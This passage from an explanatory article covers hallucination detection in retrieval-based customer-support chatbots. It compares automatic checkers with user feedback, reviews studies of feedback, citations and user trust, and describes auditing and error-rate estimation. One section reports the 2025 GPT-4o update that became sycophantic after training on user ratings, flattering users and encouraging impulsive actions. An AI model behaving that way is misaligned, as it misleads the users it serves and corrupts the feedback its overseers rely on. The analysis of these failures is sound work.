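A wrong document has the same effect, for example when a line from the Premium plan's page appears to support the promise about the Standard plan. A checker is also unlikely to flag "I couldn't find that in our help pages" when the retriever missed the right page. If the retrieved articles don't fit the conversation, Zimmerman and colleagues warn that a checker will flag almost everything, including true statements.

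Some researchers build this limit into their definitions. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that comparing an answer with the retrieved passages is enough to tell whether the answer is accurate. This is true only if the passages are correct, current and about the right subject. Yu and colleagues, like Bouke, acknowledge that their checker will pass an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong passage.

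An operator can reduce the problem by giving the checker more information, such as the date of each page or the results of a second search. But if the company has changed the plan without updating any page, no search of the collection will reveal the change. A customer who tries to add a third user will discover it, and may report it.

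## The case for user feedback

Users see what happens when they act on an answer, so they can find errors that a checker misses. For example, they may get an error message or send a support request that nobody answers.

Users also know their own field. A data protection lawyer may know that the GDPR requires no public registry of assessments, even if the retrieved passages don't mention it. And users know what they meant to ask. If the retriever returns the Premium plan's page and the model describes that plan accurately, the page supports every claim in the answer. But a customer who pays for the Standard plan may notice that the price doesn't match the bill.

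User feedback also concerns questions that customers really asked. In the legal study, the system that did best on machine-drafted questions did much worse on questions written by an expert, so a company can't be sure that its own test questions resemble those its customers ask.

Users mostly notice when an answer is false, not when the retrieved passage fails to support it. If an answer promises email support and that service exists, users have no reason to complain that the passage didn't mention it. User feedback therefore can't replace a checker that compares answers with the retrieved passages.

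### Ratings, reports and reactions

Explicit feedback is a rating or report the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a reaction inferred from what the user does or writes next. The examples below show how a customer might respond to the promise of email support.

| Kind of feedback | Example | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A click on "thumbs down" | The customer disliked something about the answer |
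| Written report | "The plans page doesn't list email support" | Which claim to check, and why |
| Correction | "No, the Standard plan only has the forum" | Which claim to check, and a possible right answer |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | The customer thinks there is an error somewhere |
| Rephrased question | "I meant the Standard plan, what do I get?" | The answer may have missed the question |
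| Request for clarification | "Are you sure about the email support?" | The customer doubts a particular claim |

The last four are implicit when they simply occur in the conversation. They need no button or form and can contain more information than a rating, but they are harder to interpret. For example, "What address do I write to?" is a request for more information, and it suggests that the customer believed the promise.

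Praise is an even weaker sign of accuracy. A customer may reply "Great, thanks" before trying the email support. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they saw users praising models for fulfilling inappropriate requests.

### Finding feedback in conversations

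Companies have too many conversations for people to read, so researchers use a model to look for feedback. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a whole conversation, a description of each kind of feedback and some worked examples. The model labelled every user message after the first as positive feedback, one of four kinds of negative feedback (the last four rows of the table), or no feedback.

To test this, the researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. Some came from a site where people compare chatbots, and the others from a free chat service whose users had agreed to share their logs. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages were feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. The model did much worse, with a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. For every 1,000 messages with feedback, it would find 359 and wrongly mark about 229 others as feedback. It chose the right label for only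 49.0% of messages.

On an easier set of short excerpts, recall was 69.2% and precision was 100%. The precision means little because the last message in every excerpt was feedback, so false positives were impossible.

Even the 61.1% is worse than it looks. By the researchers' counts, 271 of the 327 follow-up messages in the fully labelled conversations contained feedback, so a program that marked every message would have had a precision of 83%. The share is so high because the definition of feedback is broad enough to include messages such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which ask for an improvement without reporting an error. A company looking for hallucinations would mainly want the corrections, complaints and expressions of doubt, and picking those out requires the finer labels that the model got wrong half the time. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably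 do better, but a company should still test one on its own conversations.

Genuine feedback may also reflect a personal preference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They added a second step in which Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. This step kept only 47.9% of the messages. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and lacked the expertise to judge the others.

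### Correcting answers with and without feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether feedback tells a model anything it could not have worked out alone. They needed answers with known errors, so they planted some:

1. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model.
2. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer. It swapped a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so that it would delete every account.
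3. Gemini also wrote three short user messages about each error. One explained how to fix it, one named the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong.
4. A large model (again Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3 8B) each revised the faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without.
5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

They repeated the last two steps with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from a public collection of conversations. The table gives the share of problems fixed. For the planted errors, the feedback explained how to fix the problem.

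| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper's tables give different figures for the small model on planted errors, 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it. These are probably correct, because they match the results for the four types of error. With either set of figures, the gain is more than 30 percentage points.

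The large model found most of the planted errors without help, so the paper's title is too strong. But feedback removed about two thirds of the errors that the model would otherwise have left in place. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved less in a smaller test, from 48.5% to 54.7%.

A customer who clicks "thumbs down" gives much less information than one who explains the fix. To measure the difference, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the large model the vaguer messages for about 100 errors of each type. These are the shares it fixed:

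| Planted error | No feedback | Only "wrong" | Problem named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect swapped | 84.8% | 79.6% | 91.1% |
| Crucial detail left out | 84.0% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Name or number replaced | 75.0% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Logic reversed | 83.3% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Average | 81.7% | 84.9% | 90.9% |

Naming the problem helped about three times as much as saying only that the answer was wrong. For swapped causes and effects, saying only "wrong" seemed to do harm, although the difference of five answers in 100 could be chance. These figures come from the paper's appendix and compare results on the same questions. The main text reports 89.7% for "wrong" and 92.8% for a named problem, but compares them with 86.3% for the full set of questions, which makes naming the problem look less useful.

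The small model depended more on the details of the feedback. It fixed 49.2% of errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when told the problem and 80.8% when told the solution. This gives the software company a reason to put a text box next to the rating buttons. With a comment such as "There's no email support on my plan", a reviewer can go directly to the faulty claim instead of checking all three, as a thumbs-down would require.

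The results on planted errors probably overstate how useful feedback from real users would be. The model that planted an error also wrote the feedback about it, so the feedback was always right, whereas real users are sometimes mistaken. The real conversations avoid this problem, but a revision there counted as successful if it did what the user had asked, even if the complaint was mistaken. The automatic judge was also much less reliable on real conversations. Its agreement with human annotators on whether a revision had solved the problem fell from a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors to 0.24, not far above chance.

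The study also did not test retrieval. The models had no passages to consult, and none of the planted errors was an unsupported addition like the promise of email support. A model with the help page in its prompt might notice that the promise is unsupported without a customer's help, or it might miss the error again.

### Is feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about feedback as training data. They took answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o mini write two replacements for each, one from the user's question alone and the other from the question, the original answer and the feedback. A reward model then compared the two replacements.

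On conversations from the chatbot comparison site, the replacement written with feedback won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original question, and 48% of the time when it was also given the feedback. So even with the feedback, the reward model did not favor the answer that took it into account.

The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 replacements of each type. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Higher scores are better on both.

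| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, no feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, no feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, comparison site | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, comparison site | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, free chat service | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, free chat service | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback improved three of the four scores on the short questions and lowered all four on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said. This may help when a question is vague but hurt when the instructions are precise.

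Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback was useful but the judges failed to recognize that. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of two revisions, one made with feedback and one without, without showing it the feedback. The decisive cases are those where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, because a good judge should always choose that revision.

| Decisive cases | Number | Judge chose the corrected answer |
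|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations, small model | 274 | 54% |

In the real conversations with the large model, the judge preferred the uncorrected answer 62.8% of the time and called the rest ties. These figures are the most striking in the paper but also the least certain, because the automatic check determined which answers were corrected, and its results barely matched human judgments on real conversations. The judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the uncorrected answer. The 54.6% for planted errors is more reliable but still a poor result for a strong model.

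When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the faulty version at least 96% of the time. It had trouble when the answers also differed in many other ways. Revisions made without feedback more often changed only the tone or layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that these cosmetic changes misled the judge.

They also found that a model tends to miss the same errors when it judges answers as when it writes them. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers from the small model, where only one answer in each pair had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases if it had been able to fix that error without feedback, and in 72.2% if it had needed feedback. A company that uses the same model to answer questions and to check the answers may therefore miss some errors at both steps. A customer's complaint is especially valuable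 for these errors because it doesn't depend on what the model can recognise.

This reply answers the first half of the case against feedback better than the second. A biased judge could explain why replacements written with feedback lost the direct comparisons. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training themselves, and bias alone doesn't easily explain why GPT-4's scores rose on the short questions and fell on the complex ones. Feedback may still help to correct an individual answer but make poor training data. For finding hallucinations, the first use matters more, since a reviewer can use even a noisy complaint to decide which answer to read.

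### Tests built from flagged conversations

OpenAI also uses feedback to choose test questions. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, the company collected ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It removed identifying details and measured how often the new model made errors in the same conversations. A model grades the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), this grader can search the web, and the results include error rates for individual claims and for whole answers. The test therefore measures whether answers are true rather than whether a set of passages supports them.

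The results for GPT-5.5 depend greatly on whether one measures individual claims or whole responses. OpenAI reports that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The company explains that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were right. OpenAI may mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. If GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response, 10% of them were wrong, and errors were independent, about 65% of its responses would contain an error. Lowering the share of wrong claims by 23%, to 7.7%, would reduce this to 55% if responses stayed the same length. At that error rate, it would fall by only 3%, to about 63%, if GPT-5.5 made a quarter more claims per response, or about 12.5. The extra claims would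 cancel most of the improvement, and a user who needs an answer without any errors would hardly notice the new model's greater accuracy.

The claim-level rate is often the more impressive one to report. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced ChatGPT's new default model in May, reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It gives no corresponding figures for whole responses.

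In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a measure that uses user reports more directly. The test now counts responses that contain any error and, separately, responses that repeat the error the user flagged. If a customer had flagged the promise of email support, a new answer that dropped the promise but gave a wrong limit of "5 users" would fail the first measure and pass the second. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged ones significantly less often, so fixing known errors evidently didn't make the rest of its answers much more accurate.

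OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones. The differences were largest at settings where the model responds quickly and reasons little. An appendix added later that month gives similar results for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

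OpenAI warns against reading any of these figures as the error rate in everyday use. It expects the rates to be much higher than in production because the flagged conversations are unusually likely to cause hallucinations. Comparisons between models are safer, though not entirely fair. If the older model made some of the flagged errors, the test includes questions chosen because that model failed on them, but none chosen because the new model did. This bias affects the count of repeated errors most.

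Outsiders can't check how much this matters. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but doesn't specify whether this is the test with flagged conversations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the published rates changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed back. OpenAI attributed such changes to corrections and ordinary variation between test runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

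A software company could build a similar test from its own customers' reports and rerun it after every change to the prompt or the retriever. It would show whether the system still promises email support, but it would cover only errors that customers had noticed and reported.

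## How many errors users fail to notice or report

A company can find an error through a customer's complaint only if the customer notices that something is wrong, reacts, and objects to the incorrect claim. Some errors are missed at each step. A customer who believes the promise of email support has nothing to report. One who discovers that the plan has no email support may close the chat without complaining. Another may write "your support is terrible", which a reviewer could easily read as a complaint about the staff rather than the answer.

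Supporters of automatic checkers and supporters of user feedback disagree mainly about how many errors pass through all three steps. If few do, feedback misses most hallucinations, however useful each report is.

### Failures without a complaint

The largest count comes from Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs that users shared in return for free access. They left out immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. Potts and Sudhof called a failure "visible" if the user reacted to it, for instance by correcting the model, showing frustration or repeating the request.

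In 79% of the 62,557 conversations found to contain a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

"Failure" here covers much more than hallucination. In the most common pattern, the conversation stopped with the request unresolved. In another common one, the model gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't asked. The closest match to the promise of email support is what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Each of these three patterns occurred in more conversations than the 7,632 with a visible failure. The count also doesn't distinguish people who noticed nothing from people who noticed and left, because both are silent.

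Three models first tagged each conversation with observations such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted, using a summary of the tags but not the conversation. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of these decisions when given the same summaries, but the two models agreed on only 86% when they worked from the conversations alone. Agreement on the "factual error" tag was modest, with a kappa of 0.49. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations while designing the categories, but they don't report how often the final labels matched a person's judgement.

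The 79% also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object to the answer, which made any failure almost certain to count as invisible. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which better estimates how often users stay silent about a failure while they are still talking to the model. The 79% is closer to the share of failures a company wouldn't hear about, since customers who leave after a wrong answer don't report it either.

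The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. The drop is plausible, although Opus was judging some of its own answers. The result on visibility means little, because no users saw the new answers, so none could object to them.

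The follow-up also raises doubt about the main figures. If 79% of all failures were invisible but only 50% of failures in longer conversations were, then at least 57% of the single-message conversations must have failed. The failure rate in the sample of 2,000 was 41.7%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company that monitors AI products and benefits if ordinary feedback looks inadequate. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels.

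### Noticing an error and mentioning it

Users may notice more errors than they report. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an AI assistant, then marked the hallucinations in each reply. They marked significantly more hallucinations in their 2,124 conversations than outside annotators did in 1,856 conversations between an assistant and a simulated user.

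People may be better at spotting errors in answers to their own questions, but the participants may also have received more errors. They asked more specific questions, for example about weather forecasts or web addresses for courses, and such questions led the assistants to invent more. They also talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

In the same study, participants volunteered no feedback on the answers in 72% of the conversations and only praise in 25%. Just 3.3% of the conversations contained any negative feedback. Some conversations probably had no errors to complain about, so these figures don't measure how many errors participants noticed but didn't report. But a company that waited for complaints would have had about 70 of the 2,124 conversations to examine, whereas asking the participants directly produced a judgement on every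 reply.

Some users don't give their opinion even on a site built to collect opinions. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations but only 12,652 votes on Search Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models with web search.

### Why a usual-sounding detail is hard to notice

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports a small check of what users accept, based on 50 random conversations from PRISM, a collection in which people from many countries talked to language models and chose between answers. Most of the conversations were about advice or opinions. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. With so few answers, the true share of factual answers with errors could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

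Most errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title by a real author. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Yet 49% of PRISM's 1,500 participants mentioned truthfulness as a quality they wanted, more than any other quality. After repeated testing, one user who knew a lot about Italian comics did catch the model inventing things.

The promise of email support within 24 hours is a very plausible error. The model may have added it because descriptions of other software plans often include similar promises, and customers who have read such descriptions will find it normal for the same reason. The rest of the sentence is correct, and customers don't see the passage that would show the promise was added.

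The consequences of an error also come late. A customer told that a plan allows five users when it allows three will find out when they try to add a fourth. A customer wrongly told about email support may not need it for months, and by then may blame a slow support team rather than the answer.

The made-up figures below follow 100 customers who receive each error, assuming that the plan has no email support.

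| | "5 users" | "Email support within 24 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who receive the error | 100 | 100 |
| Notice that something is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Complain | 12 | 2 |
| Name the faulty claim | 10 | 1 |

In both columns, one in five users who notice the error complains, but the company gets ten usable reports of wrong limits and one of the other error. It would conclude that its system mostly gets the limits wrong, although the two errors are equally common. This is an inference from how such errors arise, as the studies above did not compare how often people notice usual-sounding errors and odd ones.

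### Citations that raise trust

A link to the source could make an unsupported detail easier to notice, but only if readers follow it. It may instead reassure them.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people, representative of adults in the United States. The participants read AI-written search answers on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how much they trusted them. References raised trust just as much when they were invented or broken as when they were valid. The effect was significant for only three of the nine topics when each was analysed separately.

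Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the model was of each passage. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. Participants who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them. But references led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they don't simply make readers careless.

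In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10, and recorded who looked at the citations. Answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although valid links raised trust more.

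Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked a random, irrelevant link, the citation no longer raised their trust in the answer above that for answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that chance could explain).

In ordinary use, readers seem to check even less. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The data included 12,593 Google searches that produced an AI summary, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew Research Confirms Google AI Overviews Is Eroding Web Ecosystem*. PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* reports that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to such pages. Many readers who didn't click may have had no reason to doubt the summary, and some probably knew enough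 to judge it without a source.

The votes on Search Arena fit this picture. Miroyan and colleagues had a model check, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. They then estimated how the number of citations of each kind related to the chance that users preferred an answer. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In the statistical model they used, if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a coefficient β gives the answer with one more unit of a feature this chance of winning:

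P = 1/(1 + e^−β)

Irrelevant and supporting citations were associated with nearly the same advantage, with a result of about 57% for both. Citations that contradicted the claim showed no significant advantage. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that users liked.

Experts who can consult the sources behave differently. *SciArena* (2025), which covers a similar site for questions about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers on that site. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

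A help-desk customer is probably more like a user of Search Arena than like a researcher judging papers in their own field. A citation to the plans page would also be harder to recognize as faulty than the random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, because the address is correct and the page supports two of the three claims. To find the error, the customer would have to open the page and notice that the support terms are missing.

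### Who complains, and about what

Some users are more likely to catch errors than others. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. They suggest that many users in this field are experts who can spot mistakes and are willing to argue. Code is also easy to test, since a faulty command often produces an error message at once. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, men, liberals and people in cities were more likely to check citations, though the researchers are cautious about this result because the sample was small.

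The software company would therefore get complaints mostly from experienced customers, and mostly about things they can try immediately. Even if it received many reports about setup commands and few about contract terms, the system might be making more errors about contract terms. To estimate the overall error rate, the company would need to check a sample of answers that nobody complained about.

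Some complaints are also wrong. One PRISM user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and mistook the correct answers for propaganda. A company that counted every complaint as an error would have marked those answers as hallucinations.

### Approval is not accuracy

Praise from users can mislead a company more than their silence. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

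In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says its GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off" before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because trials with users had gone well.

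The problem was flattery, not hallucination, and OpenAI attributes it to a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't prove that ratings alone caused it. But users with the same preference could easily reward unsupported details. Customers would rather hear "Yes, you get email support within 24 hours" than "I couldn't find that in our help pages", and a customer who rates both replies on the spot has no way of knowing that the second is better.

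OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, and says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But the software company shouldn't count positively rated answers as correct, because an answer can get a thumbs-up and still contain errors.

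## Turning user reports into confirmed cases and an error rate

User reports can help a company choose which answers to check first, but they don't show how common errors are.

An example shows why, though its figures and all later ones about the software company are invented. Suppose the company's system gives 100,000 answers in a month, and 8,000 of them contain an unsupported detail, such as the promise of email support. Users flag 3% of those 8,000 answers (240) and 0.5% of the other 92,000 (460), for a total of 700 flags. Only 34% of the flags are correct, and the flag rate is 0.7% while the true error rate is 8%. At first, the company knows only the total number of flags.

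### Logging what the model received

To judge a complaint, a reviewer needs the text the model was given when it answered. If the company has edited its plans page since then, the current page may support a claim that the old one didn't. The log therefore needs to include the exact version of the page, not just a link to it.

| Logged item | Entry for the Standard-plan answer |
|---|---|
| Question | "What does the Standard plan include?" |
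| Passages | Plans page, version of 3 November, with the text and rank of each chunk |
| Prompt | Full text of version 14 |
| Model | Exact version and settings |
| Answer | Full text, with the citations that appeared on the customer's screen |
| Checker | Its version and its verdict on each claim |

In a talk AI Engineer published, a speaker from the automation software company Zapier recommends logging data in the same form the system uses when it runs. A logged case can then become a test with little extra work.

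### Asking customers what is wrong

Zapier once received about 10 pieces of feedback a day, nearly all from frustrated users. According to jxnl.co's *How Zapier 4x'd Their AI Feedback Collection (Vitor)* (2025), the company then enlarged its rating buttons and asked after each test run, "Did this run do what you expected it to do?" Feedback rose to about 40 a day and included plenty of praise. Zapier changed the buttons and the wording together, so the effect of the question alone is unknown. 567 Labs' *Feedback Collection*, a consultant's guide, reports a fivefold increase from replacing "How did we do?" with "Did we answer your question?", but gives no supporting data.

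Neither question would reveal the promise of email support, because the answer did address what the customer asked. A company looking for hallucinations could ask "Is anything in this answer wrong?" and offer these replies:

- "Yes, this part is wrong." The customer marks the sentence and can add a correction.
- "It may be right, but it didn't help me."
- "I can't see where this comes from."
- "No, it's fine."

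People find more errors when they know what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without a checklist, only one to three experts mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one noticed faulty citation details only because their own name was wrong. With a checklist, five found invented citation information. The company can give its reviewers a checklist, though few customers would fill in a long one.

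Some errors become apparent only later, so customers should also be able to report old answers from their chat history or through a support request.

### Checking a report against the log

Some users call an answer a hallucination when only its source is missing. Chourey (2025) describes this in *When AI Sounds Right But Isn't Enough*, drawing on work on AskNeedl, a system that searches companies' documents. When citations were slow to appear, users suspected that valid answers were hallucinated. One asked whether an answer came from the company's documents or from the internet. The system had retrieved the right document, so the display needed fixing rather than the model.

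A reviewer can separate such cases from real errors in five steps:

1. Split the whole answer into claims, because the customer may have marked the wrong one.
2. Compare each claim with the logged passages and label it supported, contradicted or unsupported.
3. If a claim is supported, check whether the passage was still current when the system answered.
4. If a claim is unsupported, check whether the passages answered the customer's question at all. If they didn't, search the rest of the collection for one that does.
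5. Put the case in one of the four groups below, or reject the report and note the reason.

| Group | Example | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing passage | The customer asked how quickly support replies. No retrieved passage mentioned it, and the model made up a time | Retrieval, or the help pages if none has the answer |
| Outdated document | "3 users" matches the page, but the company now allows two | The page, or the ranking if a newer page exists |
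| Unsupported detail | The passage gave the plan's limits, and the model added email support | The prompt, or a checker that removes such claims |
| Contradicted claim | The passage gives 3 users, and the answer gives 5 | The model or the checker |

The made-up reply time in the top row is also an unsupported detail, but it gets its own group because it needs a different fix. hamel.dev's *How should I approach evaluating my RAG system?* likewise advises evaluating retrieval and generation separately.

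One AskNeedl case involved an outdated document. A user asked whether a company's promoter (its founding or controlling shareholder) had increased its stake in the last six months, and the system answered yes, citing a filing from March 2023. The filing was real but more than six months old. The search had ranked older filings above newer ones.

Chourey's team did all this without special software. *From Patterns to Progress* (2025) describes a shared spreadsheet with the problem queries, links to the correct documents, and tags such as "hallucination", "citation missing", "partial answer" and "retrieval gap". The team then changed the ranking, the prompts and the display of citations without retraining the model. The account shows that the routine is practical, but Chourey doesn't report error rates before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much they helped.

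In the invented example, reviewers would confirm 240 unsupported details among the 700 flags. If 60 of the other 460 flags concerned outdated pages and 40 concerned contradicted claims, nearly half of all flags would lead to an error worth fixing. The error rates below cover only unsupported details, to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Keeping the case as a test

Once the company has fixed an error, it should keep the case as a test and rerun it after every change. In a January 2026 post, Anthropic describes how teams without such tests wait for complaints, reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has broken. Zapier went from 23 hand-written tests to 383 drawn from real use. According to jxnl.co, these showed that a new OpenAI model did worse on some of Zapier's tasks, and Zapier delayed the switch until it had adjusted its prompts.

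The test for the Standard plan needs the question, the logged passages and two requirements. The answer must say that the plan includes 3 users and 50 GB, and it must not promise email support. Without the first requirement, a system that declined every question would pass. Chourey's team kept about 200 such queries, each with the expected behaviour and a list of "red flags", such as a missing date or the wrong company.

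The company should run the test both with the logged passages and with a fresh search. If the answer is right with the logged passages and wrong after a fresh search, the retriever is the likely cause. Each version of the test needs several runs because the model's output varies. If the mistaken promise of email support still appears in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it 11% of the time. The company can count repeated errors separately from new ones, as OpenAI does with flagged conversations.

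A fix can also correct the reported answer but break others. An instruction never to mention email support would pass this test but spoil answers about the Premium plan, which includes it. The test set therefore also needs related questions and some questions that the system answered correctly before the fix.

### Estimating the error rate from a random audit

The company can't calculate the error rate from the 240 confirmed reports, because it doesn't know that users flag only 3% of faulty answers. The most direct remedy is to check every claim in a random sample of the 100,000 answers. If reviewers find an unsupported detail in 32 of 400 sampled answers, the estimated error rate is 8%.

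Chance affects which answers end up in the sample. For a share p in a sample of n, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 5.7% to 11.1%, so the true number of faulty answers is probably between 5,700 and 11,100. Halving the interval's width would take a sample about four times as large.

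The interval doesn't allow for errors that reviewers overlook. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read the same 80 test conversations with a coffee brand's ordering assistant. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. The software company should have two people read at least part of its sample, without seeing user ratings or the checker's verdicts.

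Sampling can also focus on risky answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples risky content more often, then weights each item to correct for the oversampling. For a fixed number of labels, this method found violations 6 to 11 times as often as sampling by views alone.

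The software company could use its checker in the same way. Suppose the checker flags 15.6% of answers. Reviewers read 200 flagged answers and find 82 faulty, then read 200 unflagged ones and find 4 faulty. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives:

0.156 × 82/200 + 0.844 × 4/200 = 8.1%

The margin is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with 2.7 for the simple audit, and the reviewers read the same number of answers.

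### Correcting the checker's count

A checker can also read all 100,000 answers. Suppose it catches 80% of the faulty ones (6,400) and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones (9,200). It flags 15,600 answers in total, so its raw error rate is 15.6%, almost twice the true rate of 8%.

The company can correct this if it knows how often the checker errs. Let r be the true rate, s the share of faulty answers the checker flags, and f the share of sound answers it flags. The overall share of flagged answers, p, is then:

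p = s·r + f(1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (p − f)/(s − f) = (0.156 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 8%

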